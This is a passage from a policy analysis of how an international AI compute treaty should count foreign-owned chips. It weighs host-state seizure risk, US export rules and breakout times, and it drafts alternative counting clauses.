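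The home state can also put pressure on the people in charge by fining the parent company, prosecuting its executives, taxing its foreign operations or refusing it government contracts. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). No such tax exists yet, but the United States could impose one without any host state's permission. Under company law, a parent can also normally replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns, wherever that subsidiary is.

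American export law already regulates access to advanced chips by the nationality of the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for these chips even at a site in another country. The requirement dates from 2023 and covers, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

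Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them in a third country. The US government had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect that day, narrows that exemption considerably.

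Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the data center takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need the license. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

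Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is less than 1% of the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster in Norway. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule counts data centers together if they share their workload over a network. The control also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers.

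Just Security warned in July that Chinese companies could rent chips in the UAE without the old license limits. The November rule closes part of that gap because it is in part 744 of the export regulations, and the July exemptions do not override that part's end-use controls. G42 should therefore need a license to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Two companies could therefore install identical chips in Malaysia, and only the one without an American parent would need a license. The US government apparently trusts its control over American companies enough to treat American ownership as a safeguard.

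All this is good evidence that Washington can direct what its companies do abroad in normal times. It supports counting compute by ownership less clearly, because much of Washington's power comes from the American origin of the technology. The remote-access rule binds Malaysian owners of Nvidia chips as well as American ones. If every chip subject to the rule counted as American, the US total would include nearly all the advanced AI chips outside China, including those that Malaysian companies own and use at home.

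The rule is also new, and Commerce is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier deals "contestable". A more serious weakness in a crisis is that the rule's main penalties for a foreign operator are fines and the loss of future chips. Under the notice, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter licensing. A host state that has seized a cluster has probably already accepted such consequences.

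### Whose order the staff would obey

If the Norwegian government requisitioned the 100,000 American chips, it might order the local operator to stop the owner's jobs and keep the machines running, while the US government ordered the owner to shut them down. Each order would be valid under the law of the state that issued it, and the data center's technicians would have to decide which to follow.

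Most of the data center's staff would probably obey Norway. They live there, the police would be on site, and refusing could mean a fine or prison. Some laws also make it an offense to obey a foreign order. The EU's blocking statute of 1996, for example, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover chip exports, but a government in a dispute could pass a similar law that does.

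Employing Americans at a data center in Norway would make the staff somewhat less likely to cooperate if the Norwegian government seized it. An American engineer might refuse to work, or leave, because she could be prosecuted when she returned home. But while she is in Norway, the police there can detain her as easily as her colleagues.

The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia is a comparable real case. The Dutch headquarters worked under court-appointed management that the Chinese owner opposed, while the unit in China told employees that they could refuse instructions from the headquarters. In both countries, the business followed local managers backed by the local state. The events in the Netherlands are the better evidence against counting compute by ownership, because the host state prevailed over the owner there, whereas in China the two were on the same side.

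The staff's choice matters only if they have the credentials to carry it out. At a site that the owner runs from California, local technicians may be able to replace a cable or a failed drive but not start a job. Even if Norway cut the network connection before engineers abroad could erase anything, its own people could not immediately use the machines. The American order would still have kept Norway from getting any computing that day.

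The United States would not have had use of the cluster either. Its company could stop the cluster but could not keep training on it while Norwegian police kept the owner away from the machines. In peacetime, the home state can both use the chips at an American-run site and deny them to the host. Once the host objects, the home state can only deny them, and only until the host breaks back into the machines or replaces the software. Supporters of ownership-based counting tend to treat this power to deny the chips as the power to use them.

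If the same chips were operated on the terms of Amazon's European cloud, the result would be nearly the opposite. Local staff could still log in after the connection to the United States was cut, and they would have the software and experience to keep the cluster running. The parent company could dismiss the local directors, but a Norwegian trustee could reinstate them the same day. The US government could only withhold updates and new chips, which would take effect slowly, and Norway would have a working cluster in the meantime.

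Operating agreements can also change faster than buildings. A host might accept an American operator to get its first chips, then demand local administrators ten years later, when the owner has invested billions of dollars in the site and would find it hard to refuse. A country that assigned chips to the home state because Americans held the credentials would need to know about every such amendment, including those in private contracts. Inspectors could ask the operator to show who can log in, and test whether the site still accepts commands when its foreign connection is switched off. These checks would show only who could run the cluster that day, since a new administrator account can be created in minutes.

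## From possible seizure to a number

A compute account is a number of chips, so including the risk of seizure requires saying how many chips that risk adds. This depends on *C*, the number of foreign-owned AI chips in the host state; *p*, the chance that the host seizes them in a given year; and *u*, the share of them it could then use.

Expected gain = *p* × *u* × *C*

Worst-case gain = *u* × *C*

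The expected gain is an average over the many years or hosts without a seizure and the few with one. The worst-case gain is what the host gets if it seizes the compute. It is the worst case only in assuming that the host decides to seize. If *u* is a middling estimate, a seizure that went unusually well for the host would yield more.

The average is the right measure for setting fair shares. Suppose the members of an agreement divide a permitted amount of compute by population, or charge each member for inspections according to how much compute it has. The amount counted for a country should then reflect the benefit it can expect from the chips, and a 2% chance of having them is worth very little. It would be unfair to count a whole cluster against a country that will probably never use it.

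Security against breakout requires planning for the worst case. A country that has held back its own AI program because others promised to stay within a limit gains nothing from most hosts behaving well. Unlike an earthquake, a seizure happens when a government chooses, and it will tend to choose a time when the chips are most useful. The chance of seizure in an average year is therefore a poor guide to the chance in the year when it would matter most. Based on the airliner insurance figures, the risk in a rare crisis year could reach 45%, which would make the expected gain almost half the worst case.

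### The chips planned for Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, American and Emirati officials were negotiating a draft deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced AI chips a year until 2027, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). G42 would get one fifth of the chips, and American companies building data centers in the country would get the rest. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the deal might last until 2030. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who led the talks, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (The Star, 2025).

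One year of deliveries under that plan makes *C* 400,000. I assume *p* is 2%, which is within the wide range that the short record of AI data centers allows. I also assume *u* is 50%, a value between the case where the host inherits a trained local staff and the case where it cannot log in.

Expected gain = 0.02 × 0.5 × 400,000 = 4,000 chips

Worst-case gain = 0.5 × 400,000 = 200,000 chips

For dividing compute fairly, the American chips would add 4,000 to the UAE's total, only 4% of the 100,000 that G42 would own. For assessing security, they would add 200,000, which would triple the total. Adding all 400,000 would overstate even the worst case, unless the host could use every chip.

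Actual deliveries were far smaller. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security, although the US government had authorized up to 35,000 chips for the company eight months earlier. The war with Iran had disrupted supply chains and probably slowed construction. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected start for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt site, so the first 200 megawatts would hold about 70,000.

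The plan also left room for G42 to own the entire cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their portions, a possibility Just Security raised in 2025. *C* would then be zero, because the site would have no foreign-owned chips. Yet the UAE could gain use of the American portions by having G42 end the leases. The formula measures the gain from taking foreign property, so it leaves out compute that a host could recover from its own tenants.

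### How fast the chips could work

Whether 200,000 chips are dangerous depends on what they could do before anyone stopped them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, and lists its length as an open research question. For a training run, most of the answer comes from one division:

time = operations in the run ÷ (*u* × *C* × speed of one chip × utilization)

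The speed comes from the chip's specification. Nvidia rates a board of eight B200s, its leading chip when the deal was under discussion, at 36 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, and without it the speed is half as high, or 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second per chip.

Utilization is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. Meta reached about 40% when it trained Llama 3, so 30% allows for a less experienced team. The seized chips would then perform

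200,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 1.35 × 10^20 operations a second.

At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 741,000 seconds, or nearly nine days. A run of 10^27 takes about 86 days.

Both runs would be very large by the standards of the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations. Its commentary estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took 3 × 10^24 operations. The seized chips could perform that many operations in about six hours and would pass the treaty's limit in about two.

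These times assume that all 200,000 chips work on one job, which would be difficult. At the failure rate Meta saw on 100,000 GPUs, a job on twice as many chips would fail about every nine minutes. Without fault-tolerant software like Meta's, the job could spend nearly all its time restarting. The host could instead split the cluster into six jobs of about 32,000 chips, but a run of 10^26 operations would then take 54 days, and one of 10^27 about a year and a half.

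The clock also starts only when the machines are running, and an operator without passwords or management software could lose weeks before that.

### How long the others need

The owner would notice a seizure within minutes and tell its government, so most of the delay would come from choosing a response and carrying it out. The draft treaty sets unusually short deadlines. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the United States and China then agree on an inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

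Even if the two governments agreed instantly, those steps would take up to six days in order. In that time the seized chips could perform 7 × 10^25 operations, or 70% of the 10^26 run. If they skipped the complaint and called for an inspection at once, the host could still perform more than 11 times the draft's limit before it had to admit inspectors. Inspectors would know what was happening, but they could not force a government that had just sent in soldiers to switch off the machines. Sanctions might take months to have an effect. A military strike would be much faster, but few governments would order one over a training run unless they thought it extremely dangerous.

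Finke (2026) offers a more practical yardstick in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommending that a country give four months' notice before leaving an agreement that limits the size of training runs. Finke considers a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them, so the members need time to stay ahead. The recommendation is based on how quickly such sites can be built. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months.

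A government that seized existing data centers could complete a run of 10^27 operations in 86 days, with 36 days to spare for getting the machines to work. Building that capacity would take far longer. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months on average to connect a data center of only 100 megawatts, according to Just Security.

The time looks longer if the harm to avoid is a change in who leads, rather than a single forbidden run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover this and restart its own program before the follower catches up. But if the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

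In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement once the response window falls below 6.9 months. On the same assumptions, a pause with a follower that had 4.4 months of catching up to do could not hold from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact figures.

The 200,000 seized chips would not put the UAE in that position. They come to about 455,000 H100-equivalents, under a tenth of what Google alone owned at the end of 2025. But research speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of compute, so with everything else equal, a tenth of the compute gives about a third of the speed.

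Gan's example also assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it discovers the breach, so the only delay is in detection. A seizure is detected almost immediately, but the response is slow. Better monitoring would therefore help less against a seizure than against a secret project. A plan agreed in advance, with penalties that start automatically, would probably help more.

### Which input changes the verdict

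The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. The times are for the seized chips alone.

| Assumption | Expected gain | Worst-case gain | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 9 days | 86 days |
| *p* = 0.03% | 60 | 200,000 | 9 days | 86 days |
| *p* = 45% | 90,000 | 200,000 | 9 days | 86 days |
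| *u* = 10% | 800 | 40,000 | 43 days | 429 days |
| *u* = 90% | 7,200 | 360,000 | 5 days | 48 days |
| *C* = 70,000, the likely first phase | 700 | 35,000 | 49 days | 490 days |
| *C* = 1.2 million, three years of the plan | 12,000 | 600,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 8-bit training at 50% utilization | 4,000 | 200,000 | 3 days | 26 days |

For fair shares, *p* matters most because it is the least certain. Raising it from 0.03% to 45% multiplies the expected gain by 1,500. But it doesn't affect the worst case or the breakout times, so people who disagree about how likely a seizure is can still agree on how fast the host could break out.

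The size of the forbidden run matters more for security than anything in the table. If the other parties need four months to respond, they would be too late to stop a run of 10^26 operations under every assumption listed. Whether they could stop a run of 10^27 depends on *C* and *u*, because the host needs about 140,000 working chips, or 35% of the 400,000, to finish it in four months.

Inspectors can count *C*, so disputes will mostly be about *u*. It could be close to 90% at a site that local staff already run and close to zero, at least for the first months, at one that the owner runs from abroad. Outside help could raise *u*. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who studies AI data centers, told the news site Transformer that Gulf states could give China access to their chips over the cloud, or train models and send them there. A host that seized a cluster could make the same offer to any ally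 with good engineers. The ally would then get much of the benefit, and a limit on the host's account would not reveal that.

The last row of the table assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, as the draft treaty's own cost estimates do. The B200 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, whether or not it contributes as much to the model. A run therefore reaches the legal threshold sooner. If a treaty set a threshold without saying how to count operations, interpretations of it could differ by a factor of two.

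The chips that the host already owns also affect the result. With G42's 100,000 chips at the same speed and utilization, the UAE could perform 10^26 operations in 17 days and 10^27 in 171 days without seizing anything. Adding 200,000 seized chips cuts those times to about six and 57 days. The UAE could therefore finish the smaller run within the parties' four-month response time even without a seizure, but it could finish the larger run in that time only with seized chips. Because it starts with 100,000 chips, it would need only about 40,000 more to finish the larger run within four months, so a *u* of 10% would be enough.

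The parties can also reverse the calculation to set a limit. If they need 30 days to respond and want to prevent a run of 10^26 operations, no host should be able to use more than about 57,000 B200s. For a run of 10^27, the limit is about 570,000. G42's planned chips alone would exceed the lower limit, while the whole first year's delivery would fit under the higher one. Whether 200,000 chips are dangerous therefore depends on which activity the parties want to prevent and how long they need to respond.

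### From "could seize" to "should count"

Even a correct estimate of the chips a host state could seize does not show that they should count toward that state's total. Counting them also assumes that a limit should cover the compute a state can quickly command, and people have several reasons to reject that assumption.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to almost anything on a government's territory, since the government could seize it, yet nobody counts the foreign airliners at a country's airports as part of its air force. Defenders can reply that an airliner would need a lot of work to become a bomber, whereas an AI chip is exactly what the agreement limits. A foreign warship is a closer comparison. In August 1914, Britain took over two battleships that its shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire and used them in its own fleet.

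The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers, addressed the danger of seizure. Article XVII forbade a member at war to use warships that it was building for another country, or had built but not yet delivered. The treaty banned the use of these ships instead of adding them to the builder's tonnage. A similar clause for AI chips would place no burden on hosts in peacetime, but a government that sent soldiers to seize the chips could break that promise too.

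The objection is stronger for data centers in neighboring countries. A strong army can seize those too, so if everything a state could seize counted toward its total, large powers' totals would include their weaker neighbors' chips. An invasion is usually slower, costlier and easier to see coming than a police operation at home, but that reply makes the number of days until the chips are running matter more than whose territory they are on. If a host would need a year to unlock a cluster, the case that it "quickly commands" the cluster is weak.

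Another objection is that a seizure would be visible, so an agency could leave the chips off the host's account and add them only if the host seized them. This works well for setting fair shares, because members can adjust next year's quotas or fees, but it works for security only if the response is faster than the forbidden run. Under the draft treaty, countries update their chip registers every 90 days, and a run of 10^27 operations could start and finish between two updates. An emergency correction could be much quicker, but it would only record that the host was over its limit.

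Counting the chips in advance helps only if the limit is low enough to keep some of them out of the country or to make the host give up some of its own. If the UAE's limit were a million chips, all 500,000 could count toward it and the breakout would take just as long. People who want to count latent control therefore have to defend a particular limit as well as a rule for attribution.

The home state also has latent control, possibly more than the host state. Richardson and colleagues find that American legal claims cover most of the world's compute, though a legal claim does not by itself give control. In peacetime, the American owners of the 400,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could switch nearly all of them to government work without replacing staff or forcing entry. On the worst-case measure, that gives the United States close to 400,000 chips and the UAE 200,000.

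CSIS points out that compute, unlike oil, can't be captured in a single place, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers. The host controls the energy and data centers, and the United States has a strong hold on the chips and software, so neither can be sure of using a cluster against the other's will.

A security calculation can assign the same chips to both countries because it estimates what each state could do if it broke the agreement. The United States and the UAE could not both use the chips at once, but either might take control of them first. In a fair division, counting the chips twice would be an error, because the shares would add up to more than the whole. The UAE would gain proportionally more from taking them. If the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents at home, all 400,000 chips would add about 6% to its compute, whereas half of them would triple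 the UAE's.

Finally, counting the chips might make a seizure more likely. A host that uses up its allowance on American chips gives up the chance to own that many itself, and in a crisis its leaders could claim the cluster on those grounds. This is speculation, since no agreement has tried counting chips this way. A clause stating that attribution creates no right to the chips would answer the legal claim but probably wouldn't remove the resentment. Counting would also give the host a reason to accept fewer foreign chips. If *p* doubled to 4% and *C* halved to 200,000, the expected gain would stay at 4,000 chips while the worst case fell to 100,000, which would be a good trade-off for anyone worried about breakout.

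The legal effect is more troubling. If the 400,000 American chips count toward the UAE's limit from the start, seizing them would not change its total, so the seizure would break the law on foreign property but not the limit on chips. If the chips counted only toward the United States' total, a seizure would raise the UAE's total from 100,000 to 500,000, and the other parties could invoke the violation at once. An agreement that counts the chips in advance therefore needs a separate clause that makes seizing them a violation, whatever the total.

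## Writing the counting rule

A counting rule has to specify the fact that decides which account a chip belongs in, such as where it is located or who owns it. Once a treaty does that, governments and companies have a reason to change that fact. The wording therefore has to be clear in ordinary cases and still work when someone tries to get around it.

Take a host with 100,000 chips of its own and 400,000 that belong to American companies, the same split as in the first year of the Abu Dhabi plan. The United States has another 15 million at home, and the host's limit is 300,000. (The limit and the American figure are invented, and all the numbers are in H100-equivalents.)

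### Five rules

Location-based counting takes one sentence:

> A Party's account consists of all AI chips on its territory, whoever owns or operates them.

Inspectors can apply this rule without reading contracts. The host's total is 500,000, so it has to turn away 200,000 American chips or give up some of its own. Chips at sea are in no country's territory, so the clause also needs to count them toward the sender's total until the receiving country confirms their arrival.

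Ownership-based counting needs a test of nationality:

> A Party's account consists of all AI chips, anywhere in the world, owned by the Party, its nationals, or a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the Party's territory.

The host's total is now 100,000, which leaves room for 200,000 more chips of its own. The word "belong" leaves a loophole, because if the host requisitioned the American chips, they would still belong to the American companies. The host's total would stay at 100,000 while its army used 500,000. A seizure would put the host over its limit only if the treaty also counted chips toward any state that takes control of them without the owner's consent.

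A treaty could also keep both ledgers at once:

> Each Party has a territorial account, for AI chips on its territory, and an ownership account, for AI chips that it or its companies own anywhere. Each account has its own limit.

This avoids double counting, because each chip appears once in each ledger. Each ledger adds up to 15.5 million for the two countries. The parties could base fees and quotas on ownership and use the territorial limits to guard against breakout. In the example, a territorial limit of 500,000 and an ownership limit of 300,000 would let the host keep the American site but stop it from filling all the space with its own chips if the Americans left. However, every country has to negotiate two limits instead of one.

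A discount for safeguards starts from location and subtracts the chips that the host probably couldn't use:

> Foreign-owned chips count toward the host Party, except for the share that the agency certifies the host could not use within 120 days of seizing them. That share counts toward the owner's home state. A certificate lapses after one year, or as soon as inspectors lose access.

If the agency certifies 50%, the host's total is 300,000, exactly at its limit. This rule follows the seizure argument most closely, since a chip that local staff already run counts for more than one they can't log in to. But it also lets a technical agency decide how many chips a country may buy.

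The last rule counts by ownership and adds a pledge:

> AI chips count toward their owner's home state. No Party shall, without the owner's consent, use or let others use chips on its territory that count toward another Party. The host and the owner's home state shall each report a breach within 24 hours. Once inspectors confirm the breach, or the host refuses them entry, the chips count toward the host and the measures in the annex take effect, unless all members of the council vote to stop them.

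This clause, like the Washington Naval Treaty's clause on warships built for another country, forbids use but not possession. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests in its notes that the US government could bring chips into monitored sites through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. The distinction matters because a treaty that banned every taking of foreign-owned chips would also ban takings meant only to enforce it.

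Two governments must have the duty to report because a host may act in secret at first, as the Dutch did for almost two weeks with Nexperia. The voting rule also matters because the council in the MIRI draft starts with the United States and China as its only members and makes its own decisions by consensus, so either could block a response against a friendly host. Under the model clause, the response goes ahead unless the council decides to stop it, and either country could block that decision.

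The annex also needs a measure that would hurt a host already under an export ban, because halting chip deliveries would not. The host could, for example, agree in advance that the owner may shut the site down remotely and that local staff who refuse to run seized chips commit no offense. A government that broke the pledge could also repeal that protection, but until then its judges and technicians would have a legal reason to hesitate.

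| Rule | Host's total | US total | Host's total after it requisitions the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 500,000 | 15,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Ownership only | 100,000 | 15,400,000 | 100,000 |
| Both ledgers | 500,000 by territory, 100,000 by ownership | 15,000,000 by territory, 15,400,000 by ownership | No change in either ledger |
| Location with a 50% discount | 300,000 | 15,200,000 | 500,000 once the certificate lapses |
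| Ownership with a pledge | 100,000 | 15,400,000 | 500,000, and a breach of the pledge |

Under the rules based on location alone, ownership alone or both ledgers, the host can requisition 400,000 chips without changing any number that the other parties watch. The pledge fixes that, and drafters could attach it to any of the other rules. Both ledgers with a pledge is probably the strongest combination, because the territorial limit restricts what a host can seize, the ownership limit restricts what it can buy, and the pledge gives everyone else an agreed point at which to act.

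### An American rule with both kinds of limit

The US government has already written rules that mix location and ownership, though for exports rather than a treaty. On January 13, 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It placed the United States and 18 allies in a top tier with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, were in the bottom tier. The roughly 150 countries in between, including the UAE, Malaysia and India, faced caps.

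Each middle-tier country had a single cap. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that officials would presume approval of chip exports to the country until it had received 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, and would then deny further licenses. The cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. Because it was set in performance rather than number of chips, it did not grow as chips improved. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the same allowance at only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of its GB300s.

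Other limits depended on where a company had its headquarters. A company based in the top tier could apply for trusted status, which let it build data centers in most of the world. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) quotes the main conditions. The company could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any single country there. CSIS adds that American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

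The government measured these percentages by ownership, adding up the chips of the company, its parents and all its subsidiaries. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed trusted status. A treaty could usefully copy that requirement, because someone would then have to identify the operator. Most importantly for the seizure argument, Covington notes that chips under this authorization did not count toward the host country's cap.

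The example host would have had three separate allowances:

- Its own 100,000 chips would have been twice the ordinary country cap. But according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.
- A national company that met the security standards could apply for its own allowance, which would reach 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.
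- The 400,000 American chips would have come under the 7% limits of the companies that owned them.

A single company would need about 5.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide to place 400,000 in one middle-tier country (400,000 ÷ 0.07). Google, with around 5 million at the end of 2025, could have placed about 350,000. The five largest American owners together had about 14 million, 71% of a world total of roughly 20 million. If all five had received trusted status, they could have placed

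14,000,000 × 0.07 ≈ 1 million

in one country whose own cap was 50,000. To someone worried about seizure, this exemption would be a hole 20 times the size of the cap.

The officials who wrote the rule mainly wanted to stop chips and model weights from reaching China, and for that purpose an American owner with strict security is a reasonable safeguard. Their choice shows that a well-informed government was willing to attribute large foreign sites to their owners. It is weaker evidence that other countries should do the same, because most of the companies were American and the United States gained the most from the exemption.

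The 7% limit restricted how much compute a host could hold, but only as a share of each company's total. For every million chips a company added worldwide, it could have placed another 70,000 in the same country. A limit meant to prevent breakout should be a fixed amount, because the compute a host needs for a training run doesn't increase when a company expands elsewhere.

Caps also change where companies build. Brookings predicted that each trusted company would pick three countries, probably large markets such as India and Brazil, and fill its 7% limit in each. That would use 21 of its 25 percentage points and leave little for other countries. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data center capacity had been on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, nearly half of it suitable for advanced AI chips. At about 150 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, that portion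 would hold over a million H100s, more than 20 times the country cap. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would also probably have exceeded the company's 7% limit.

In CSIS's view, the rule was worst for countries whose planned sites were not meant for the large American cloud companies. Such a country could have added computing most easily by inviting those companies in, since their chips did not count toward its cap. An exemption for foreign owners therefore encourages a host to take in more of the chips it could later seize.

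The rule had a smaller loophole for small orders. An organization could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these did not count toward the country cap. The rule attributed each order to the buyer's ultimate parent, so one company could not split a large purchase among its subsidiaries. But 30 unrelated universities and firms could have bought 51,000 between them, more than the country cap.

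None of these predictions was really tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, when most of the requirements were due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access for Chinese companies.

### What the draft treaty leaves open

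The MIRI draft assigns duties to states by "jurisdiction". Under Article IV, a party must not exceed the training limits itself and must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Under Article V, each party must make sure that all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities open to monitoring. Neither passage mentions ownership or control, and the draft's 20 definitions do not include jurisdiction.

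Both governments have a claim to jurisdiction over the American data center in Norway. This overlap is useful for a duty to prevent something, because both governments would have to stop a banned training run and neither could excuse itself by pointing to the other. But the same wording does not settle which country's total should include the data center's chips. The drafters did not need to settle that, because the limits in these two articles apply to training runs and clusters, not to the number of chips a country has.

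The overlap causes more trouble in the chip register. Each party lists "their" large clusters, with the location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and network connections. Norway and the United States could each take "their" to include the American site, or each could leave it to the other. If both list the site, inspectors can match the serial numbers and remove the duplicate, but if neither does, they have nothing to match. A treaty should therefore ask for both entries.

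The draft also doesn't require an entry for the owner. A treaty that counted compute by ownership would have to add entries for the legal owner, its ultimate parent, the operator, and any lender with a claim on the chips. For a discount or a pledge, it would need to record who holds the administrator credentials.

The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* describe how a government could find chips "owned domestically" through reporting laws, sales records and interviews with technicians. Most of these tools would also work on foreign-owned chips, but a government that took the phrase literally might not look for those. In the notes, the "domestic government" would also monitor privately owned data centers alongside the international agency. At a foreign-owned site, that presumably means the host government, which is awkward if the host might also seize the chips.

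Article VI of the MIRI draft requires the treaty's technical body to authorize and track every sale or transfer of AI chips. Under Article V, a party must also give at least 14 days' notice of a planned transfer, and inspectors may watch it. These provisions would cover a shipment of chips across a border, but they might well not cover the sale of a company that owns chips, such as the share sale that G42 has considered. The treaty should therefore treat a change in control of a company that owns chips as a transfer of those chips.

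Newer work has not obviously settled which country a foreign-owned chip should count toward. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 into categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, but none of the categories covers this question. They assess only technical feasibility and explicitly leave out "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions". Under their principle, any site with enough capacity to violate the agreement must be under control, so the owner's nationality is irrelevant. Finke's 2026 proposal to limit the size of training runs can also do without national totals. A treaty has to answer the question only if it sets a total for each country.

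As the MIRI draft notes, the Washington Naval Treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name, and its members supplied inventories of their large warships. A chip treaty could similarly list each large data center in an annex, with the account or accounts it counts toward. The largest sites are few enough for negotiators to argue over one at a time, and a named entry leaves less room for later dispute than a general definition of ownership. The general rule would apply only to unlisted sites.

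Taiwan's status makes any rule based on a "Party's territory" highly contentious, because counting chips there toward China would concede Beijing's claim, while a separate national account would reject it. Nuclear safeguards offer a way to handle this. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. The MIRI draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI, which could include a separate total for Taiwan without taking a position on sovereignty.

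### How states and companies would get around a rule

Under location-based counting, a small host country can sell the use of its allowance. Suppose the United States reaches its limit of 15 million chips, and ten countries with unused allowances of 300,000 each let American companies build there. American companies would then direct 18 million chips, 20% above the US limit, without any country exceeding its allowance. The hosts would collect rent and tax, and they would have 3 million chips within their borders that they could seize. A host that wanted its own AI industry would instead turn foreign data centers away.

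Ownership-based counting leaves the opposite loophole. An American company at its limit could sell chips to a local firm and rent them back for their whole working life. The same engineers would run the same models on the same machines. Accountants have long treated such leases according to who benefits from the asset, and a treaty could do the same. For example, it could count chips toward the renter's home state if the lease gives the renter exclusive use for more than a year.

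A company can also move chips just before a count. Physical moves are slow and visible, and the MIRI draft requires approval for each one, but a change of ownership takes only a signature. If inspectors checked holdings only once every 90 days, a firm could sell its chips on day 89 and buy them back on day 91. Counting the highest total during the period, instead of the total on the last day, would remove the benefit of doing this. The MIRI draft already forbids parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid bringing them into declared sites, and drafters could extend that ban to changes of ownership.

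Under one exception in the draft, a party may move chips in an emergency for "safety or security reasons" and tell the treaty's bodies as soon as practicable. A host that had just seized a cluster could move the servers and call it a security measure. The exception should apply to foreign-owned chips only if the owner agrees to the move.

Two states may also each argue that a site counts toward the other's total. Suppose a joint venture owns 200,000 chips, and 49% of its shares are American-owned, a local state fund holds 40%, and investors in several other countries hold the rest. The United States says no American parent controls the company, while the host says the largest shareholder is American. Each would gain 200,000 chips of headroom if the other gave way. A clause could remove this incentive by counting disputed chips in full toward both countries until they agree. This is temporarily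 unfair, but it gives both governments a reason to settle quickly.

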